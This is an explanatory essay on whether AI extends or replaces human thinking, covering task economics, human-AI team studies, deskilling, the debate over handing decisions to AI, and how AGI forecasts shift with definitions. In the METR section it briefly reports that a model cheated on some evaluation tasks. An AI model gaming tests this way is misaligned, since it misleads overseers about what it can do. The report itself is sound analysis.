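The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim that external processing can be part of someone's mind, as when a person always carries a calculator and regularly uses it.

Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also forget the address if she got drunk. Clark and Chalmers say what matters is whether the information is usually there when the person needs it. A critic might add that Otto has to read his notebook, as he would read a street sign, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and the notebook form a single system, reading only moves information within it. But the critic disputes that they form a single system, so the answer shows only that the view is consistent.

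Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They expected the internet to fail several of these conditions for most users.

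### Is a chatbot like Otto's notebook?

Clark thinks some AI could be part of a person's mind. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes an interview in which Clark says that outside information is part of someone's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. He expects people to get used to this as "we routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I."

An assistant that keeps a record of what its user has read and decided could work much like the notebook. A chatbot's answer to a new question is different, because the user has never seen it before, let alone accepted it. The trust condition also has the odd result that a gullible user who believes every answer has a more extended mind than a user who checks each one, because only the gullible user meets the condition. That may correctly describe what the gullible user believes, but it doesn't show how to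 use AI well.

AI can also change what people are trying to do. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses drawing and writing as examples of thinking in which a generative system helps shape a person's intention as well as carry it out. Someone who asks for help with a poem about the sea may like a suggested verse about a dead father and finish with a poem they never meant to write. This differs from Otto's notebook, which only gives him back what he put into it.

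*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* also draws on the related tradition of distributed cognition, which studies how people, tools and established practices share mental work. This approach avoids arguments about whose mind a thought belongs to, but it doesn't settle whether AI replaces anyone. For example, officers, charts and instruments share the work of navigating a ship, but a set of computers could share the same work without any officers.

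### Taking the person away

Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of someone's mind. For example, one partner in a very close couple may remember things for both, and a waiter may know a regular customer's favourite dishes. An AI system could therefore be a thinker in its own right and still extend a person's thinking. To judge whether the system is replacing the person, it is more useful to ask who sets the goal, who can check the result, and whether the work would continue without them.

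Clark and Chalmers point out that people who lose a tool of this kind become less capable, just as if they had lost part of their brain. The reverse experiment is to remove the person and see how much worse the work gets.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal? | Who can check the result? | What if the person leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and his notebook | Otto | Otto, by going to the museum | Nothing happens |
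| A student who hands in a chatbot's essay | The teacher | The teacher, but perhaps not the student | The teacher could get the same essay from the chatbot |
| A manager who gives an AI agent a long task | The manager, though the agent chooses the steps | The manager, if skilled enough | The agent finishes and then waits |
| An imaginary company with only AI staff | AI systems, within limits that the owners set | Perhaps nobody | The company carries on |

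Setting an AI's goals can keep people in charge even if the AI does the thinking. In the same way, a prince who commissions a symphony sets the goal and may be a good judge of the result, but the composer writes the music.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. In such cases, people can supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. But judging a research plan or a business strategy may take nearly as much skill as producing it.

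Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that language models depend heavily on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. GPT-6 Astra worked out for itself what each ARC-AGI-3 game required, so formulating tasks now depends less on people. Evaluation still seems to depend largely on them, as models in Epoch AI's tests rated their own work above better work by humans.

AI can also remove the need for a person's thinking without imitating it. Fletcher and Khan suggest asking which parts of human competence AI systems replicate and which they bypass. For example, satellite navigation lets a newcomer drive a taxi without memorizing the streets, even though it doesn't reproduce an experienced driver's memory of them.

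### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists mostly avoid the question of whose thinking it is by dividing jobs into tasks. In a task model, each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the worker has more time for the others, and an hour spent on them may become more valuable because it now leads to more finished work.

Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a report, nine on research and drafting and one on deciding what to recommend. If AI makes the first nine hours' work instantaneous, the report still takes an hour, so the consultant is at most ten times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

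1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The table shows how many times faster the whole job becomes.

| Share of the job that AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 1,000 times faster | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Removing the last 1 per cent of human work makes little difference when AI is ten times faster than a person, but it makes the job about eleven times faster when AI is a thousand times faster. The faster AI becomes, the more an employer gains by removing the last human step, even if the person is doing it well. Checking is also a human step, so if the consultant needs half an hour to check the draft, the report takes an hour and a half and the greatest possible speedup falls from 10 to 6.7.

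Whether the consultant benefits depends on demand. If clients want twice as many reports at the new price, consultants will work 80 per cent fewer hours in total. Demand would have to rise more than tenfold before they worked more than they do now. Pay depends on how many people can do the remaining step. Good judgement is scarce and could become very well paid, but if the only step left is clicking "approve", almost anyone could do it.

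Scientists seem to be running into a bottleneck of this kind. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. The estimates are the scientists' own, and Google, which sells AI, was one of the organisations behind the survey. Even if the estimates are accurate, saving seven hours in a forty-hour week makes someone only about 1.2 times faster.

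### Work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks what happens when no task needs a human. He defines AGI as knowing how to use computing power to do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work through machines. This makes it possible to automate everything, but some tasks might use too much computing power to be worth automating. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

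Restrepo then divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

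In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every bottleneck task, though people may do some of them too. He argues that if only humans did a bottleneck task, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy, so automating it would eventually be worthwhile. The theory of comparative advantage implies that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at everything, but in this model it doesn't guarantee that people will keep any bottleneck task to themselves. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computers are more useful elsewhere.

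If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the available computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Before AGI, people and machines need each other, and more machines make workers more valuable. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. A worker earns the value of the computing power that the worker saves, so wages don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy.

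Suppose replacing all workers would take 1,000 units of computing power. When computers also supply 1,000 units, workers receive half of all income. At 10,000 units they receive about 9 per cent, and at 100,000 about 1 per cent, although their wages are the same in all three cases.

The fall need not be immediate. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and assumes that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion people would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the world's computers. If computers' total power doubled every year, they would take between 13 and 23 years to catch up, or less if AI could do a person's work with fewer operations than a brain uses.

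Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce things in the old way, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least what they would there. The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this and expects AGI to help increase the supply of such things. The argument also applies only to workers' combined earnings, so some workers could lose a great deal. Wages adjust gradually if shortages of computing power slow the transition, but if a lack of new methods slows it, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that required it.

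Growth in Restrepo's model never becomes explosive, even when AI does all the science. If computing power grows at a rate *g*, output eventually grows at *g*(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2, for example, 10 per cent growth in computing power gives 15 per cent growth in output. But Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate whatever AI does. The model therefore can't rule out the feedback loop that I. J. Good described, which would include AI helping to build more and better computers.

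Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes rigorous predictions possible. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic.

Restrepo's title comes from applying the removal test to everybody. If half of all people stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed", a claim about production. He thinks that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by giving a patient a tireless team of artificial therapists. This is plausible when people want to get better, but less so when they want another person's company. People still watch human chess champions, even though programs have played better than any human for decades.

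### Do people and AI do better together?

To show whether a person adds anything, an experiment has to test people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone. But on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

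When people were better than the AI, working together improved the results, but when the AI was better, adding a person made them worse. Suppose an AI reads 90 per cent of scans correctly and a doctor reads 70 per cent correctly. If the doctor overrules the AI on a random fifth of the scans, together they get 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 per cent right. That is 16 points better than the doctor alone, but four points worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the doctor would have to overrule it mainly when it is wrong, which is difficult for someone who is worse at reading scans.

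Combinations of people and AI did worst at making decisions and better at creating things such as text, though few of the experiments involved creation. Nearly all the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete. If the pattern still holds, better AI has probably increased the number of tasks in which a human partner makes the result worse. Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that these tasks don't yet include open-ended research, where the models had trouble identifying the main findings and a skilled person could still improve the result.

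### Lost skills

A person who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations in the three months after.

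All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. But the study didn't assign patients at random, and the later patients or working conditions may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The study also doesn't show how long such an effect lasts. If the effect is real, its importance depends on whether the AI is always available. Clark and Chalmers would say that a tool can be part of someone's mind even if it is occasionally unavailable, but a patient examined during an interruption would still depend on the doctor's unaided skill.

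There is a similar concern about students. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* describes a randomised experiment in which some students had help from ChatGPT and others from a human expert. Their essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT group did much less to plan, monitor and check their own thinking, which the experimenters called "metacognitive laziness". The same review also cites research in which generative AI had small to medium benefits for higher-order thinking, for instance by offering other perspectives and repeated feedback. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, think generative AI is likely to substitute for students' thinking. The evidence so far suggests that AI's effect on students' thinking depends a good deal on whether they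 question its answers or just accept them.

### Understanding, consent and accountability

Students usually write essays in order to learn, but two equally good essays can reflect different amounts of learning. A chatbot can give a student a correct account of photosynthesis, but it can't understand photosynthesis for the student, just as a friend can't exercise for them. A defender of the extended mind might say that the student and the chatbot understand it together. That seems reasonable if the student can use the chatbot to tackle new problems and notice mistakes, but not if the student only passes on its answers. People are often happy to have a result without understanding it, and few drivers, for example, could explain how their engines work.

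Consent is harder to delegate to AI. Even if AI could predict with perfect accuracy whether a patient would agree to an operation, a surgeon who relied on the prediction instead of asking would be operating on someone who had not agreed. The prediction is only information about the patient, who still has to give consent. Patients can authorise someone else to decide for them, and perhaps they could authorise an AI system, but the authorisation has to come from them.

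Accountability means that someone can explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The Vatican holds that only human beings can be moral agents, as part of its case that human intelligence differs in kind from AI. People who reject that view still face a practical problem, because an AI system has no money or freedom to lose. Companies are held responsible for harm without having minds of their own, so a legal system might find a way to hold AI responsible too, but companies have assets, and directors whom a court can punish.

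Making a person formally responsible for AI's decisions may not help much. An official who approves 500 of them an hour has about seven seconds for each and can't seriously answer for any of them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that overestimating AI's abilities can lead institutions to misplace trust, responsibility and authority. Underestimating them can also do harm, for example if patients die because a hospital insists on a less accurate human diagnosis.

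In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Restrepo's model is compatible with that conclusion. If judging court cases is supplementary work, people could keep doing it for reasons other than speed or cost without slowing the economy.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

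In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry argued publicly about whether to hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) argues that society is close to a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. The dispute began with a report on the news site Axios. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that the same reasoning applies to curing diseases and preventing disasters.

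Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using principles that come from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

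Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. He would accept pauses in some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and limits on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes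 that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same words as Amodei. He called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" and said people must remain in control (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed. Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", though he also supports technology that would enhance human brains.

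Some of the disagreement is about whether a handover is avoidable. Dean Ball's lecture *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily those of his employer, OpenAI, considers how people can keep control of their institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will take over, not a belief that this would be good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who held this view. The developer did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he feared human extinction more. Someone who expects a handover therefore may not want one, and Mills's phrase "will, and in many cases should" covers both the expectation and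 the wish.

The comparison with self-driving cars supports Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance better than it supports a general handover. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, so statistics can show that AI is the better driver. People don't agree like this on how to distribute wealth. No one can show that AI does it better until people decide what "better" means, and deciding that is a large part of governing. The economy Amodei described in 2024, in which AI systems judge what to reward, seems to count as governance.

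Many decisions require both prediction and value judgment. When a hospital chooses who will receive a donated kidney, AI could be shown to predict well how long each patient would live with it, but how much a patient's age should count is a question of values. A hospital that bought a system to make the whole choice would hand over the value judgment along with the prediction, perhaps without noticing. Faster AI also adds to the pressure to hand over whole decisions, because it could get more done in the time spent waiting for each human approval.

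Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, describes a column in which the journalist Ezra Klein worries about this kind of drift, where people hand over their lives "decision by rational decision" to systems they no longer understand. Fondacaro answers that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, and that the institutions and markets around AI matter more than how clever it is. He is right that ignorance alone doesn't take away control. A voter who knows nothing about interest rates can still help vote out the government that appointed the head of the central bank. Similar control over AI would require people with the authority to overrule a system and enough skill to recognise when they should, and the colonoscopy study is a reason to worry about the skill.

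## How much do AGI forecasts change with the definition?

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so it is unclear how soon people will have to decide whether to hand authority to AI. Forecasters disagree partly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds, and partly because they use "AGI" for different events. Changing the wording of a question can shift the forecast more than a year of dramatic news about AI does.

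### Two questions, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A total of 774 answered one about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

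The FAOL date is surprisingly late. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If so, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet the researchers expected FAOL later even in their near-term forecasts, giving a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 but of FAOL only by 2037.

Earlier surveys in the series produced the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, calls the employment question "logically similar" to the HLMI question. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the respondents put HLMI 45 years away and AI that outperforms humans at all jobs 120 years away.

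| Year of survey | 50 per cent chance of HLMI | 50 per cent chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by five times as many years.

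Both survey questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." This contradicts the claim by Sarma and colleagues, in their report for RAND, that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which would explain a long delay. In another passage, they attach the older, looser definition of HLMI to the result, instead of the one Grace and colleagues used. A long gap would make sense on the older definition, since doing most jobs as well as a typical person is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human authors say the errors they had to correct included confusion between distinct concepts.

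The looser definition comes from an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Half of its respondents gave 2040 or earlier as the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing. In one group, the median answer was 2048 but the mean was 2092, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean.

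Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap in their results, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have thought FAOL required adoption, despite the instruction. Finally, the FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

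The last of these explanations seems the most promising. Because the definition says "every task", one task that is hard to automate is enough to delay HLMI, but a reader can easily picture typical tasks instead. Someone who has just named the hardest job to automate is more likely to apply the definition as written. The explanation based on physical work fits less well, because the jobs people named were most often in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

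Forecasts also change with the wording of the question, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For HLMI, the first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the usual range for such framing effects, which Sarma and colleagues give as 10 to 15 years. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, and the published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

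These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's models produced a proof of one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, about three years later. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun surveying a panel of experts repeatedly, but its published results are mostly about AI's effects and particular achievements.

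### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues may have misread FAOL, but the distinction they had in mind is useful. They divide the arrival of AGI into three stages:

- A system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- People use the capability widely, in products or in their daily work.
- Society changes measurably, for example in productivity, employment or the balance of military power.

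An AI researcher may predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both will be right if the capability appears in 2030 and takes 15 years to change the labour market. They would disagree only if the researcher expected a shorter delay. HLMI refers to the capability, while transformative AI is defined by its effects.

The length of the delay is uncertain. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. A similar delay would put the economic effects of a 2030 AGI between 2050 and 2070. AI may spread faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company, which is the slow step Kapoor and Narayanan stress. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might shorten the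 delay by helping with its own deployment.

### How much later is a higher bar?

For the first stage, one can estimate how far a stricter definition moves the date. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and an AI system that succeeds usually takes much less time.

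Suppose that this horizon doubles every *d* months. If a stricter definition requires tasks *r* times as long, the horizon has to double log₂(*r*) more times, so the date moves back by

delay = *d* × log₂(*r*)

For example, one definition might require a 40-hour task (a week's work) and another a 2,000-hour task (about a year's work). The second task is 50 times as long, a difference of about 5.6 doublings, so the second definition would be met about 23 months later if *d* is 4 and a little over 39 months later if *d* is 7.

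Both values of *d* are close to real measurements. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, since 2019. For the trend since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate as 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. At 129 days, the step from a week's work to a year's takes 24 months. Two forecasters who agree on the definition can still differ by a year if one uses the trend since 2023 and the other uses the trend since 2019.

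A definition can also require greater reliability. METR publishes an 80 per cent horizon as well, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed four times out of five. The table uses figures Metavert took from METR's data file. The last column shows how long the 80 per cent horizon would take to reach the present 50 per cent horizon if it doubled every 129 days.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon | Delay in months |
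|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 14 |

Requiring 80 per cent reliability therefore adds a delay of about a year. It can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50 per cent but a shorter one at 80 per cent, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true order could differ.

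Most employers would want a success rate above 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending METR's curve gives a rough estimate. On this kind of curve, the odds of success rise by the same factor each time the task's length halves. For Claude Mythos Preview, the odds are 1 to 1 at 17.4 hours and 4 to 1 at 3.1 hours, about two and a half halvings shorter. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes a little more than eight halvings from 17.4 hours, so the 99 per cent horizon would be three or four minutes. At the recent pace, that horizon would take nearly three years to grow to 17.4 hours. The true 99 per cent horizon could easily be quite different, since the curve is least certain at its ends.

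Delays from separate requirements add up, because the formula turns multiplication into addition. A definition that requires a year's work instead of a week's, and 80 per cent reliability instead of 50, moves the date back by about three years, though neither change alone moves it by much more than two years.

### Which tasks, and what counts as success

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. The human experts averaged about five years' relevant experience, but they came to each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

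METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but from different starting points, and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for one kind of work is a hundredth of the horizon for software and also doubles every 129 days, it is about 28 months behind. A definition of AGI that requires every kind of work would be met only when AI reaches the required level in the slowest kind.

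A narrower choice of tasks can make the date earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt considers difficult software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He expected AI to have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on these by the end of 2026. On METR's tasks, the trend from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April would not reach a year's work until about September 2028. Greenblatt nevertheless put the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, which suggests that a very long horizon on one kind of task is not enough for full automation.

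Even for a fixed set of tasks, the estimate depends on what counts as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. In June, METR (2026) estimated the model's 50 per cent horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equivalent to about 19 months of progress. By comparison, a mistake in the statistical model that METR (2026) corrected in March had changed recent results by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to about six weeks of progress.

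Forecast dates also depend on whether a capability counts once a company has it internally or only once it is public. According to Metavert's description of a report covering February and March 2026, METR put the 50 per cent time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. Counting internal models would make the date nearly two months earlier. At 80 per cent, the horizons were 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones, a difference of four to six months.

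The recent models are close to the limit of what METR can measure. METR regards any result above 16 hours as unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. Calculations about a year's work therefore extend the trend far beyond the evidence.

The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the step from a week's work to a year's would take about 18 months instead of 23. Any number of doublings would take less than 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so even a far more demanding definition would delay the date by only a few years. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have less reason to care which definition of AGI a forecaster uses.

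### Current forecasts and their targets

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when AI will meet written conditions for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median prediction moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site has separate conditions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, and some involve robotics. Sarma and colleagues think the predicted dates are earlier because the conditions have to be checkable, which makes them narrower than most ideas of AGI. But a robotics requirement makes the dates later than they would be under a purely mental definition, because a system might do nearly all office work and still not control a robot well enough to meet the conditions.

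Different people made the Metaculus forecast of 2033 and the researchers' forecast of 2047, and the later group had seen more than two years of further progress. The 14-year gap should therefore not be attributed to the definition alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast something closer to the third stage. Its median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Someone could agree with that forecast and still expect HLMI in 2030, in 2050 or never, because a technology can transform a society without doing every task better than people.

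*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. It was published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The first milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", arrives roughly when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all think this will probably happen in 2027. The second, TED-AI, is AI that meets the standard set by the best professionals. They give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

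Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. The dates for this single definition therefore differ by more than a year. Several of the methods rely on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so they are not fully independent of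 one another. The group says it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development very much, but its authors want companies to slow down. If companies did, and the Superhuman AI Researcher didn't arrive in 2027, that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

| Forecast | Made in | Target | Result |
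|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 50 per cent by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | 50 per cent by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | AI's effects on society | Comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | The site's own conditions for AGI | Median of about 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
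| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

The dates in the table can't all be estimates of the same event, so averaging them would be meaningless. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that forecasts have moved earlier under all the main definitions, so a change of definition can't explain the trend.

### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

Comparing one person's forecasts for several milestones helps isolate the effect of the definition. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of Greenblatt's post, reports that he gave a 39 per cent probability to an "Automated Coder" by the end of 2028, about 30 per cent to AI that matches people at AI research and development, and 19 per cent to TED-AI. If the summary is accurate, the same view of AI made TED-AI about half as likely as an Automated Coder by that date.

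Forecasts also vary among people who use the same definition. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, which they define as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They work together and built the same model, yet their medians were up to 26 months apart. They differed far more on the date by which they were 90 per cent confident that the Automated Coder would exist, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

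A simple version of their model shows where such differences come from. It starts with how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtracts 1 to get the gain, and assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI makes engineers twice as fast now, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

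| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The milestone needs engineers to be 32 times as fast | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AI already makes engineers 4 times as fast | September 2027 |
| AI makes engineers only 1.04 times as fast | About May 2030 |

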